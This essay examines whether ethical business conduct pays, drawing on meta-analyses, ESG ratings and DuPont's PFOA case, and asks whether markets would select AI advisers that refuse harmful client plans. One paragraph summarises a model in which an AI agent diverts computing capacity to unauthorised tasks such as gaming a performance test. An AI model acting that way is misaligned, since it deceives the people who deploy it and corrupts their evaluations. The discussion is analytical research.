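# Does ethical conduct pay, and will markets select for aligned AI advisers?

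## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Since the 1970s, economists and management scholars have tried to establish whether ethical companies make more money than others. Those who think they do often call their position the "win-win" view. They argue that a firm that treats people well attracts better staff, keeps its customers and raises money more easily. Sceptics answer that plenty of harm is profitable, and that companies avoid it mostly when somebody can penalise them for it. Expert opinion is divided. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of leading financial economists in which 47% denied that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) and 30% agreed that it does.

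The old question of whether ethical conduct pays now matters for AI. Businesses can ask AI systems for advice, and some of the advice they want would make them money at somebody else's expense. If ethical conduct pays, an AI adviser that refuses to help with a harmful plan serves its client's interests. Clients should then come to prefer such advisers, and commercial pressure alone would favour well-behaved AI. If harm pays, a scrupulous adviser is a worse product, and commercial pressure works against it.

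Suppose a retailer asks an AI adviser how to hide a fee, so that shoppers see a low price and learn the full one at the last step, or never. This harms the retailer's own customers, who can complain or shop elsewhere if they find the fee. They are counterparties, meaning people who trade with the firm and can change the terms or leave. Suppliers, workers and investors are counterparties too. Now suppose a factory asks the adviser for the cheapest way to discharge its waste, which is to put it in the river. This harms people downstream, who are third parties. They buy nothing from the factory, so they have no purchases to withhold, and they may not know what is in the water.

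The factory example closely resembles a real decision at DuPont, the American chemical company, which Shapira and Zingales reconstructed from internal documents. DuPont made Teflon with a toxic chemical called PFOA. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA. Executives then met to choose between giving up the chemical, keeping it and paying for equipment to cut the emissions, and keeping it without the equipment. They chose the last option and more than doubled production. An AI adviser in that meeting would have faced a real request like the factory's.

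### What counts as ethical, and what counts as paying

Ethical conduct means more than obeying the law. Ethics Unwrapped's *Corporate Social Responsibility*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, says a responsible firm goes beyond legal requirements in protecting the environment and contributing to social welfare. The encyclopedia entry *Corporate Social Responsibility* presents a scheme by the management scholars Carroll and Buchholtz that lists a company's economic, legal, ethical and discretionary responsibilities separately, so a firm can meet its legal duties and fail its ethical ones. DuPont's legal duties over the chemical PFOA fell far short of its ethical ones. The main American statute on toxic chemicals let companies keep using substances that were already in use when it took effect in 1976, including PFOA. An adviser that checked only whether the statute allowed the chemical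 would have raised no objection.

To compare ethical conduct across thousands of firms, researchers use a score called social performance. Researchers or rating agencies assign it based on their judgment of how well a firm treats workers, customers, communities and the environment.

"Pays" is the more ambiguous word, because financial performance can mean three things. Accounting profit is a year's revenue minus that year's costs. Market value is what investors would pay today for the whole firm, so it reflects their guesses about profits far in the future. Stock return is what a shareholder gains over some period from dividends and changes in the share price.

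These can easily differ. If honest retailers keep their customers longer and investors already know it, investors will have bid up the shares. The honest retailers then have higher profits and market values than their rivals, but anyone who buys the shares at the high price earns only an ordinary return. Ethical conduct can therefore pay for a firm even when researchers find no extra return on its shares, and a higher market value doesn't mean that new investors will earn an extra return.

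Most of the evidence takes one of a few statistical forms. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities fit a straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so if the correlation between social and financial performance were 0.1, social performance would account for 1% of the variation in financial performance.

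A regression fits an equation to the data, for instance

profit = a + b × (social performance) + c × (size) + error,

and b then estimates how much more profit goes with one extra point of social performance among firms of the same size. The comparison is only as fair as the list of things the researcher thought to include. Neither a correlation nor a regression of this kind shows, by itself, which of the two quantities causes the other.

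An abnormal return is the part of a stock's return that general market movements do not explain. If a stock normally rises and falls one for one with the market, and it drops 4% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return that day is −5%. Economists use abnormal returns to estimate how much a piece of news, such as the exposure of a fraud, cost shareholders.

### When a harmful plan makes money

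The basic calculation comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this account offenders need not have unusual motives. They face different costs and benefits. Applied to a company, the reasoning gives a short inequality. A harmful strategy pays when

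G > p(F + R)

where G is the gain from the strategy, p the chance of discovery, F the legal penalty and R the reputational penalty. Shapira and Zingales use nearly the same expression for DuPont.

G is the gain over the best harmless alternative, so it is usually much smaller than the profit of the whole business. The factory's G is the money it saves by not treating its waste, since it could treat the waste and still sell its goods. The retailer's G is the extra revenue it earns by hiding the fee rather than showing it.

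F covers fines, damages and settlements. R is any further loss of firm value, excluding any fall that merely corrects false accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) attribute this loss to investors, customers and suppliers changing the terms on which they deal with the firm, which reduces its expected future cash flows. R therefore depends on people who do business with the firm. These include the retailer's victims but not the factory's, and the factory's customers may not care about the harm. This fits the finding of Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, that polluters' stock market losses are about as large as their legal penalties, which implies that R is small.

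The decision depends on p, the chance of discovery, as the managers see it at the time. Shapira and Zingales calculate that polluting without the equipment was the better bet for DuPont's shareholders so long as its managers put that chance below 19%. Halving either p or the penalties halves the right-hand side of the inequality, so the two are interchangeable there, but real offenders may not respond to them equally. Becker notes a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment.

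Time belongs in the calculation too. A company that expects to pay in t years can invest the money until then, so if it earns an annual return r, the penalty weighs on today's decision as

p(F + R) / (1 + r)^t.

DuPont's largest settlement in the period came 33 years after the 1984 meeting. When a penalty is that far off, even a firm that foresees it exactly may go ahead.

The harm itself appears nowhere in the inequality. Call it H, the total cost to everyone other than the firm. H influences a profit-maximising company only so far as courts, regulators or trading partners convert it into F or R. On a simple cost-benefit view of ethics, the troublesome plans are those for which

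p(F + R) < G < H.

In the troublesome range, the firm profits, and other people lose more than it gains. Where G is smaller than the expected penalty, the plan is already against the firm's own interest, and going ahead is a mistake. The win-win view is that the troublesome range is narrow or empty.

### Whose interests the adviser serves

An AI adviser is an AI assistant or agent that recommends decisions to a client or carries them out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and readily followed its personal advice. Following the advice did not improve their well-being. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, expect AI systems to advise chief executives and political leaders and to run some organisations outright.

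An adviser can do more than agree or refuse. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes draft rules for what it should do. The adviser would raise possible harms openly, say when it disagrees, and then help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user. It would refuse only if a plan broke its principles against doing harm. Under those rules, the adviser might warn the retailer and then give it a well-designed checkout page, depending on what the developer counts as a breach. MacAskill and Davidson also consider systems that would go further and report a dangerous plan to the authorities. These responses differ a good deal in their commercial effects, because a warning takes the client a minute to read, while a refusal costs it G unless another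 adviser will help.

When people call an AI system "aligned", they may mean that it serves its client or that it serves everyone. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the two ideas separate names. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking account of everybody it affects. (By "operator" they mean whoever creates and controls the system. In the AI industry the word more often means a business that deploys a model to serve its own users, so "client" is a safer name for the party that the adviser serves.)

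Externalities distinguish social alignment from direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system creates an externality when it affects people without their agreement and the beneficiary does not compensate them. Their example is a man who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If that dismays him, the system isn't doing what he wants, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, the same software with the same effects is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

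Both invented cases fall on the social side, because an adviser that hides the fee or finds a discreet outfall has done what its client asked. Korinek and Balwit count manipulating consumers into buying "on false pretexts" as an externality, so the shoppers' choice to buy does not excuse the retailer.

The cases differ once the adviser considers the client's interests as well as its instructions. An adviser with no concern for shoppers might still tell the retailer to show the fee, because angry customers leave. Its refusal to hide the fee would look the same as a principled one. In the factory case, an adviser loyal only to its client has no reason to object unless the firm is likely to face legal consequences. Without that risk, an adviser that objects must be giving some weight to the people downstream. A good record on cases like the retailer's is therefore weak evidence of how an adviser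 would handle the factory's.

It also matters which kind of alignment a market is supposed to reward. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to an AI agent, which can divert part of it to an unauthorised task such as gaming a performance test. Diversion leaves less AI work for production, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour raises the profit from each remaining unit of useful AI work, and because the agent also values profit, it has a reason to divert less. These price changes therefore favour direct alignment by encouraging the agent to serve its owner's purposes. The effect weakens when diversion raises the risk of a loss common to all firms, because that loss cuts business income without affecting the agent's private score. The mechanism would also give an agent that faithfully carried out the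 factory's dumping no reason to stop, because that agent would have diverted nothing.

Buyers also don't necessarily buy the kind of AI they would vote for. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that users might want AI to steer everyone gently towards socially useful choices if they were asked about all the situations in which people use AI, not only their own. The factory's owner may well drink water from downstream of somebody else's factory, but buys an adviser only for their own, so the sale reflects only what they want from that adviser.

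### From "ethics pays" to "markets select aligned advisers"

Market selection is the process by which products that buyers prefer, or that make their users richer, spread while others disappear. Getting from the old claim about companies to the new one about AI takes five premises:

1. Ethical firms do better financially.
2. They do better because they are ethical.
3. The reward covers the harms that clients would ask an adviser to help with.
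4. Clients notice and reward advisers that refuse.
5. Competition is strong enough to turn that reward into selection.

Most research on business ethics concerns the correlation between ethical conduct and wealth, but the argument also needs a causal claim. If companies did good works only because they were already rich, ethical firms would still be richer on average, and yet an adviser that talked its client out of a lucrative plan would make the client poorer.

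Even a claim that good conduct causes higher profits may not cover the conduct in question. Shapira and Zingales observe that people who hold the win-win view also assume its inverse, that if doing good pays, doing harm must lose money. That doesn't follow. A company might profit both from treating its staff generously and from dumping its waste, and a broad score of social performance could still rate it highly. An adviser usually gets questions about a single decision, such as a fee or a waste outfall, rather than the company's character as a whole, so the ethical choice has to be profitable in that decision.

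Suppose the refusal does save the client money. The client still has to recognise this, which is hard. The client notices the refusal at once and finds it irritating, but never sees the lawsuit it prevented, and a rival that took the same risk may get away with it for years. Selection can still work even if clients notice nothing. Firms with scrupulous advisers would avoid ruinous penalties and outgrow their competitors, and the use of those advisers would grow with them. Forethought similarly suggests that people who rely more on AI may become more successful and gain outsized influence. But this kind of selection needs large differences in profit and a lot of time, and MacAskill and Davidson doubt that a fast transition to advanced AI would leave enough time.

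Fierce competition among AI developers spreads advisers that refuse unethical requests if refusals make clients richer and clients can tell. If refusals merely send clients to a more compliant product, competition spreads that product instead, and fiercer competition spreads it faster. Both can happen at once in different parts of the market. If penalties were heavy for cheating customers and light for harming outsiders, the successful adviser would talk a retailer out of a hidden fee but help a factory pollute a river.

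## How strongly ethical and financial performance go together

Researchers can test the first premise, that ethical firms do better financially, without explaining why they would. They score each firm's social performance, measure its financial performance and calculate the correlation between the two. Theorists disagreed about whether that correlation should be negative or positive.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for a negative link between ethical and financial performance in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. One of his examples is an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require. Friedman argued that the executive is spending the owners' money, or else making customers pay higher prices and workers accept lower wages. A scrupulous firm would then bear a cost that its rivals avoid.

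According to stakeholder theory, by contrast, successful companies have to manage in the interests of a wide range of people, including employees, suppliers, investors and civil society, as Whelan, Atz and Clark (2021) summarise it in *ESG and Financial Performance*. The idea is that people repay good treatment, with staff staying longer, for instance, and suppliers being more patient about late payment. In the studies from 2015 to 2020 that Whelan and colleagues reviewed, researchers invoked this theory more often than any other.

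### Averages and tallies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. In its simplest form it averages their correlations, giving each study a weight equal to the number of observations (n) behind it:

average r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

Suppose one study of 100 firms finds a correlation of 0.30, another of 400 firms finds 0.10, and a third of 1,500 firms finds 0.05. The plain average is 0.15, but the average weighted by number of firms is 0.07. Small studies get less weight because chance affects their results more. In a study of n firms, chance typically moves the correlation by about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 firms and 0.03 for 1,500.

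Vote counting is a cruder method. The reviewer sorts studies into positive, negative and neutral and reports the percentages. A study usually counts as positive if its correlation is statistically significant, meaning too far above zero to be a likely fluke. The threshold is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of firms in the study. A correlation of 0.11 therefore counts as neutral in a study of 100 firms and as positive in a study of 1,000. With 10,000 firms, even 0.02 is about enough. The percentage of positive studies therefore doesn't measure how large the typical effect is.

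In the largest review of this literature, the share of studies with a positive result depends heavily on how large a correlation must be to count as positive. Friede, Busch and Bassen (2015), in *ESG and financial performance*, pooled 60 earlier reviews covering about 2,200 separate studies, and had the actual correlations for 551 of those studies. When they counted any correlation above 0.0147 as positive, 80.9% of the studies qualified. Raising the threshold to 0.0733 cut the share to 62.6%, and a threshold of about 0.141 would cut it to 47.9%.

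Counting positive studies and averaging correlations can rank environmental and social conduct differently. In the vote count by Friede and colleagues, 58.7% of environmental studies were positive, against 55.1% of social ones. Yet they note that meta-analyses usually find larger correlations for social topics than for environmental ones. Some of that difference may come from their broad definition of "social", which includes research on human capital, meaning the skills and experience of a workforce. A firm can hire skilled people without treating anyone especially well.

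### Two averages that look far apart

Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, combined 52 studies with a total of 33,878 observations and concluded that corporate virtue is likely to pay. Kurtz (2008) summarizes the paper and gives its main correlation as 0.3648. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009) combined 251 studies from 35 years of research and called the overall effect positive but small. Their mean correlation was 0.13, the median 0.09 and the weighted average 0.11. A minority of studies with high correlations pulled the mean above the median.

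Most of the distance between 0.36 and 0.11 comes from a statistical correction. No one observes a firm's social performance directly. Researchers observe a score, and part of any score is error. As DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) explain, random error in the measurements makes relationships look weaker than they are. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) give the standard formula for undoing this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

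Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between firms. If half the variation in each measure is noise, both reliabilities are 0.5, the square root of their product is 0.5, and the correction doubles the correlation. The correction almost exactly doubled the correlation in the 2003 paper, which Friede and colleagues list as 0.184 before correction. Doubling the 0.11 that Margolis and his co-authors found would give 0.22.

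The corrected figure estimates how closely ethical and financial performance would go together if researchers could measure both perfectly. The formula assumes that measurement errors are random. If raters think better of a firm because it is profitable, their errors inflate the correlation, and the correction inflates it further. The Journalist's Resource's *Corporate social and financial performance*, a digest for reporters, says that Orlitzky and colleagues did find such a halo effect but judged that it did not distort their results. The uncorrected figures are still the better guide for the argument about AI advisers, because competition works on the profits that firms actually earn, including profits that come from luck.

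Without the correction, a gap remains between 0.184 and 0.11, probably because the two meta-analyses included different studies. The 2003 meta-analysis used work published between 1972 and 1997, according to Sustainability Reports' *Moskowitz Prize Study Removes Doubt Over Link Between Strong Corporate Social and Financial Performance*, an announcement of an award for the paper. The 2009 one included 106 studies from the latest decade it covered, and those had smaller correlations than the rest. Friede and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. They found no trend after the mid-1990s, but two of their four statistical tests detected higher correlations in older work, one before 1985 and the other before 1997, the period from which the 2003 paper drew all its evidence.

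The correlation also depends on which measures studies use. Orlitzky and colleagues found stronger correlations when studies used surveys of a firm's reputation, or when they used accounting profit rather than share prices. A collection of studies that uses those two measures more often will have a higher average correlation even if firms have not changed.

### Where the popular claims come from

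People who say that research has proved the business case for ethics often have a vote count in mind. Friede and colleagues state in their abstract that roughly 90% of studies find a "nonnegative" relation, and their article has more than 384,000 views on the publisher's page. In the vote-count sample, after adjustment for overlap between reviews, 47.9% of studies were positive, 22.5% neutral, 22.7% mixed and 6.9% negative. The 90% figure combines the first three categories. It is equally correct to say that 52% of the studies did not find a positive relation. The article also reports an average correlation of 0.108 before correction and 0.150 after it, which agrees closely with the result from Margolis and his co-authors but gets much less attention.

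The other widely quoted tally is by Whelan and colleagues at New York University's Stern School of Business and the fund manager Rockefeller Asset Management. They found a positive relationship in 58% of studies of companies and a negative one in 8%. Among studies of investment funds and portfolios, they reported that 59% found "similar or better" performance compared with conventional investing, which combines 33% that found better performance with 26% that found about the same. NYU Stern announced the results with the headline claim that ESG "drives" better financial performance, but a tally of mostly correlational studies can't show causation.

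The academic paper behind that report, *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* (Atz, Van Holt and colleagues, 2020), is more careful. It coded 238 studies and found positive results in 60% of those on companies but only 38% of those on investors. It also combined earlier meta-analyses. The thirteen on companies had an average partial correlation of 0.089, which holds other factors such as firm size constant. The two on sustainable funds showed returns indistinguishable from those of conventional funds.

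Atz and colleagues also say that a new study of companies has a 95% chance of finding a correlation between 0.05 and 0.13. That range is too narrow for a single study, because it describes the uncertainty about the average and individual results vary far more. The correlations in the 13 meta-analyses run from 0.004 to 0.199, and seven fall outside the range.

Friede and colleagues found an even wider gap between companies and funds, with positive results in 56.7% of company studies and 15.5% of portfolio studies. They blame market noise, funds that mix different methods of picking stocks, and fees and trading costs of around 2.5% a year. Fees can explain why a fund trails an index, but they explain less well why ethical funds only match conventional funds, which also charge fees. Investors may also have already bid up the shares of ethical firms, which would leave the funds with an ordinary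 return. An AI adviser's client is usually the company, not its shareholders' fund manager, so the more favourable company results bear more directly on the premise.

Vote counting remains popular. *From impact to income* (Ozdemir, Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña) reviewed 30 studies of sustainability reporting for GRI, which publishes the leading standards for such reports, and classed 22 as positive. In one favourable finding it describes, adopting GRI's standards went with a 0.2% rise in the ratio of a firm's market value to its assets. A tally counts an effect of that size the same as one a hundred times larger.

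The World Economic Forum's 2026 article *Is the debate about the financial value of sustainability over?* presents Project ROI, a review of 640 studies, and calls the debate "largely settled". It lists gains of up to 36% in valuation, 21% in profitability and 6% in share price. These are maximums, so they don't show how much the average firm gains. According to the article, the gains come only when companies manage sustainability well, as a core part of the business. That may be true, but it can't be tested unless someone defines "well" before looking at the profits. Otherwise, any programme that loses money can be counted as badly managed.

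### What a correlation of 0.11 amounts to

Squaring the correlation of 0.11 gives 0.0121, so differences in social performance account for about 1.2% of the differences in financial performance between firms. Other factors, such as industry, product, management and luck, account for the rest.

Another way to picture the number is to draw two firms at random and ask how often the one with the better social performance also has the better financial performance. If both measures follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance is

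1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of zero gives 50%, a coin toss.

| Source | Average correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance that the more ethical of two firms does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlitzky and colleagues, corrected | 0.365 | 13.3% | 61.9% |
| Orlitzky and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.184 | 3.4% | 55.9% |
| Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, weighted | 0.11 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
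| Friede and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.108 | 1.2% | 53.4% |
| Whelan and colleagues, company studies | 0.089 | 0.8% | 52.8% |

The last three rows come from reviews that cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviews also mostly rely on published research without adjusting for unfavourable results that may have gone unpublished.

A small correlation can still be worth money. With a correlation of 0.11, a firm one standard deviation above average in social performance, which puts it ahead of about 84% of firms, would on average be 0.11 standard deviations above the mean financially. Suppose annual profit as a percentage of assets has a standard deviation of ten points. The firm would then earn 1.1 points more than average, or an extra $11 million a year on assets of $1 billion. Most boards would want that gain if good conduct produced it.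 Friede and colleagues say that correlations of this size are common in social science and may matter in competitive securities markets. Atz and colleagues add that noisy data could be hiding a larger effect.

Defenders of the win-win view also have a more modest reply, that they don't need a large effect. If ethical conduct hurt financial performance, the correlation should be negative, and it isn't. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship makes this point in *Does it pay to be good?*, a brief on a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies: "It doesn't hurt and it just might help". The Journalist's Resource reports the same reasoning from the 2003 paper, that managers can pursue responsibility and still maximise shareholder value because markets do not penalise responsible companies.

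The average correlation between ethical and financial performance is good evidence against the view that ethical firms generally fall behind. It is weaker evidence against Friedman, who accepted that a company might profit from spending on its local community and objected only to spending beyond the point where it served the company. The studies measure the good conduct that firms chose, and managers who care about profit will tend to choose the kinds that are cheap or pay for themselves. They will reject the expensive kinds, as DuPont's executives did when they declined to pay for equipment to cut the company's emissions. Good conduct and profit could therefore go together across thousands of firms even if the conduct those firms rejected would have cost them money. An adviser's refusal matters most when the harmless option is the expensive one, and we can learn little about those decisions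 from the average correlation.

A client would find it hard to notice a correlation of 0.11, even if it is taken at face value. If a retailer compared itself with a less scrupulous rival chosen at random, the rival would be doing better financially about 46 times in 100.

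## How ethical conduct and its payoff are measured

The average correlation of 0.11 is between a score for a firm's ethics and a measure of its financial success, and either may not measure what its label suggests. The argument about AI advisers requires evidence about a narrow kind of ethical conduct, turning down profitable plans that would hurt people, and about the kind of success that helps a firm outgrow its rivals.

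### Building a score

For much of the history of this research, the usual score came from KLD, an American rating agency that opened in 1990. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, describe its data as the most frequently used in academic studies. KLD's analysts checked each firm against a list of strengths and a list of concerns, and researchers usually turned the results into one number:

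KLD score = number of strengths − number of concerns

The score subtracts a firm's concerns from its strengths, so good deeds can cancel bad ones. A factory that dumps waste in the river but trains its staff well and gives to charity has two strengths and one concern, so it scores +1. A factory that does none of these things scores 0 and ranks below the polluter. In 2014 the median firm scored 1 and the best scored 12.

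Modern ESG ratings use weighted averages instead. Refinitiv, one of the main agencies, combines 186 indicators into ten category scores. It uses these to calculate environmental, social and governance scores, and then an overall score between 0 and 100. The environmental score is a rank within the firm's own sector, so an oil company can score well by polluting less than other oil companies. Since 2020, firms have received zero instead of half marks for yes-or-no items they don't report on.

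MSCI, the largest provider of ESG ratings, scores a firm's environmental record from 0 to 10 and separately sets a weight for how much the environment should count in the firm's industry. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021), in *Dissecting Green Returns*, point out that in 2019 the oil company Exxon Mobil scored 4.2 and the electronics retailer Best Buy scored 4.1, but the weights were 48% for Exxon and 11% for Best Buy. A researcher who used only the scores would have treated the two firms as about equally green.

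### Six agencies and the same 924 firms

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that six agencies gave to 924 firms in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so one agency's ratings typically accounted for about 29% of the variation in another's. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, but credit agencies have an easier job because everyone agrees they should estimate the chance of default.

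To find out where the disagreement came from, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Two agencies may differ in scope, if one covers lobbying and the other ignores it; in measurement, if one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases; or in weights, if they give different importance to the same information. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. With an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little, so adopting common weights would leave most of the disagreement in place.

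The agencies disagree even about some facts that anyone can look up. Two of them record whether the chief executive also chairs the board, and their scores on it correlate at 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's correlate negatively, so one tends to rate firms badly when the other rates them well. Two researchers could therefore study the same firms and profits, use ratings from different agencies, and reach different conclusions about whether ethics pays.

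### Errors that shrink a correlation and errors that create one

Run in reverse, the formula for correcting a correlation shows how far random error shrinks the true one. When only the ethics score contains error, it becomes

observed r = true r × √reliability

We can use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of overall agreement among the six agencies, as the reliability. It was 0.55, below the 0.667 that researchers normally want before drawing even tentative conclusions. With a reliability of 0.55, a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as 0.15 × √0.55 = 0.11, about what the meta-analyses found. With a reliability of 0.30, it would appear as 0.08.

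The formula fails if the errors follow profit. Suppose that ethical conduct has no connection with profit at all, but that raters think slightly better of profitable firms:

score = true conduct + k × profit

with conduct and profit both in standard deviations. The correlation between score and profit is then k/√(1 + k²). If k is 0.11, the correlation is 0.11. A mark-up of about a ninth of a standard deviation is enough to produce the whole of the average correlation from nothing.

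There are two reasons to expect errors of this kind. The Refinitiv rating in *Aggregate Confusion* had an economic dimension alongside the usual three, with indicators such as growth in net income, so a study that compares that rating with profit is partly comparing profit with itself. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency that marks a firm highly in one category tends to do so in the others. This halo effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It shows that raters' errors aren't independent, and a favourable impression of a successful company could spread through its whole rating, although the finding doesn't show that raters are responding to profit.

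Firm size can have the same effect. A large company can afford staff to write sustainability reports and answer questionnaires, which raises its ethics score when raters give zero for undisclosed information. If size has a correlation of 0.4 with the ethics score and 0.3 with the financial measure, those two links alone produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 between the ethics score and the financial measure. A regression that includes size removes this effect.

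### The scores that changed afterwards

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found errors that were correlated with stock returns. They compared Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018, with scores for the same firms and years downloaded in September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to past years. The median overall score fell by 18% and the median environmental score by 44%. Only about 70% of the firms in the top tenth of the original ratings remained in the top tenth.

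The changes tended to raise a firm's environmental and social scores, relative to those of other firms, for years in which its shares had done well. The overall score, which includes governance, showed no such pattern.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner then ran the standard test of whether firms with higher environmental and social scores went on to earn higher stock returns. In the original data, each extra point of score was associated with 0.001 percentage points of extra annual return, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the rewritten data, the figure was 0.031 and statistically significant. By that estimate, a firm with a score one standard deviation above average would have earned an extra 0.94 percentage points a year. Investors couldn't have earned that extra return by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores didn't exist at the time.

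They suspect a commercial motive, because investors pay for ESG ratings and prefer ratings that predict returns. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and an innocent change of method could have had the same result. Either way, researchers who downloaded Refinitiv's ratings after the change could find a financial reward for ethics that was missing from the original scores. More than 1,500 academic articles had mentioned these ratings by 2021. Refinitiv also made further changes, altering 86% of the historical scores over six weeks in early 2021, although the underlying data had changed for only 6%.

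### What a rating leaves out

A perfectly reliable score can still be invalid if it measures the wrong thing. If all six agencies scored a firm by counting the pages in its environmental policy, their scores would match but would not measure how much the firm pollutes.

Much of the agencies' data concerns policies and reports. Their 64 categories include environmental policy, environmental reporting, greenhouse gas policies, reporting quality and membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge. Other categories cover harm, including toxic spills, corruption and anti-competitive practices. Three of the agencies track environmental fines, but Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon estimated that fines had zero weight in all three overall ratings.

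Firms can also try to raise their scores directly. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia studied what happens when a rating agency lets firms take part in the rating process. The firms reported better performance, but Cornaggia found no evidence that the improvements predicted real changes in behaviour.

Many ratings are designed to measure risks to a firm rather than the harm it does. Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues (2023) cite the standard-setter GRI for the point that most ratings assess how well a company manages sustainability issues that affect its own finances. MSCI's environmental scores are similarly meant to measure resilience to long-term environmental risks. A good score on such a rating should go with good financial results, because the rating measures how well a firm avoids expensive trouble. It is less informative about harm that falls only on other people, such as the factory's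 waste when nobody can make the factory pay for it.

None of the 64 categories records whether a firm turned down a profitable but harmful plan, and it is hard to see how one could. Three factories could have identical policies and reports even though one considered dumping its waste and decided against it, one never thought of it, and one has been secretly dumping for years. An agency that works from public information will give all three the same score. That score misses the difference between the factory that refused and the one that dumps, which is the difference a scrupulous adviser would make.

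The agency can mark down the third factory only after somebody finds the waste, which is also when the fines and lawsuits start. Ratings therefore tend to record harm when it becomes costly. Until then, the factory appears in the data as a clean, profitable firm, which also raises the measured correlation between ethics and profit. When DuPont decided to keep using PFOA, no rating agency could have known about the decision.

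### What a high stock return can mean

The measures of financial success also have problems, and stock returns are the most misleading. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $10 a share every year forever. If investors demand a return of 8%, they will pay 10/0.08 = $125 for a share. If the company makes cigarettes and many investors refuse to own it, the remaining investors may demand 10%, and the price falls to 10/0.10 = $100. The company's profits are the same, but its market value is 20% lower, and anyone who buys shares at that price earns a higher return. Selling cigarettes would therefore appear to pay in a study of returns but not in a study of market values.

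Something like this may have happened to American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which finance researchers call "sin stocks". In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) compared them with similar companies from 1965 to 2006. The sin stocks had an abnormal return of 0.26 percentage points a month, or about 3% a year, after adjusting for the market and three other common influences on returns. Their valuations were 15 to 20% lower. Institutions that have to answer to the public, such as pension funds and universities, owned less of them, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers did not. Hong and Kacperczyk concluded that investors who shun these companies give up money to those who don't, although the risk of lawsuits may also keep the shares cheap.

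Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, offered a different explanation. They used data up to 2016 and added weapons makers to the list. When they adjusted only for overall market movements, American sin stocks had an abnormal return of 0.47% a month. When they also adjusted for high profitability and cautious investment, which tend to go with high returns in any industry, the abnormal return was no longer distinguishable from zero. Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, reports a similar result from a study by Richey, in which the abnormal return of vice stocks fell from 2.5% a year to 0.1%.

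This removes the evidence for a special reward for owning sin stocks, but it hardly supports the win-win view, because the abnormal return disappears only once sin companies are compared with other highly profitable companies. The dispute over shunning also continues. Luo and Balvers's *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* finds a premium for the risk of investor boycotts that litigation risk doesn't explain. Both sides' evidence is of little use for judging ethical decisions inside a firm, though, since the sin label depends on what a company sells. It covers a brewer that treats its workers and customers well but not a software company that cheats its customers. Sin companies may also be profitable for reasons unconnected with harm, such as weak competition.

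Green stocks returned more than investors should have expected during the 2010s. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor found that the greenest third of American stocks outperformed the least green third by a cumulative 174 percentage points from November 2012 to December 2020. But based on share prices and profit forecasts, they estimated that investors should have expected green stocks to return about 1.4 percentage points a year less. They attribute the boom to an unexpected rise in concern about climate change, which made investors want green shares and customers want green products. They estimate that without the surprises about the climate and company earnings, green stocks would have done slightly worse than the others.

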